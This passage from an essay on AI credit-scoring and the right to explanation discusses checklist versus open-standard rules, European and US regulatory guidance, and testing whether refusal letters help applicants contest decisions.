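But a company can satisfy a checklist with a useless explanation. Suppose the law required the bank to name the three inputs that most affected each decision. The bank's formula has only three, so every refused applicant would receive the same three names, perhaps in a different order. A longer checklist could also require the recorded figures and the attributions. But if it was written with simple formulas in mind, it might not require the warning that people need about a random forest, that improving one figure can sometimes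 make the result worse.

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* uses credit scoring to argue that the law should require "justifiable" AI instead of explainable AI. If this is right, a more detailed list of technical facts would improve the explanation without justifying the decision. But a list can include reasons as well as facts. Guidelines that European data protection regulators adopted in 2018 recommend telling people why the categories of data are relevant, along with how the company builds a profile and uses it in the decision. State and colleagues point out that this list contains only suggestions and isn't exhaustive.

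Guidelines like these are a compromise between the two approaches, because regulators can add examples without changing the law. The Dutch data protection authority published draft guidelines on the right to explanation in April 2026, as Bodewits, Flamant and Baltus (2026) report in *What Dutch AI Decision-Making Guidance Means For Cos*. But regulators can also withdraw guidance. In 2022 and 2023, the American consumer finance regulator interpreted the duty to give specific reasons to mean that lenders couldn't use "our model is too complex to explain" as an excuse. It withdrew that guidance in May 2025, although the duty remains, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*.

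Loredan (2026), in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, examines the right to explanation through another part of the GDPR, the requirement that companies build data protection into their systems from the start. That requirement could matter more than the wording of any letter. A bank that thought about refused applicants before choosing a model might decide that a random forest wasn't worth the trouble of explaining.

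A checklist probably works best as a minimum, with the open standard applied in addition. The bank would always have to disclose the recorded figures, the comparison behind any attributions and the conditions under which a counterfactual holds. It would also have to show that its explanations enable people to contest decisions. It could test this by giving volunteers refusal letters for fictional applicants, some with a mistake in their records, and counting how many volunteers find the mistake. Testing would cost more than completing a checklist, and a bank that recruited only confident readers could still pass with letters that most of its applicants couldn't use.
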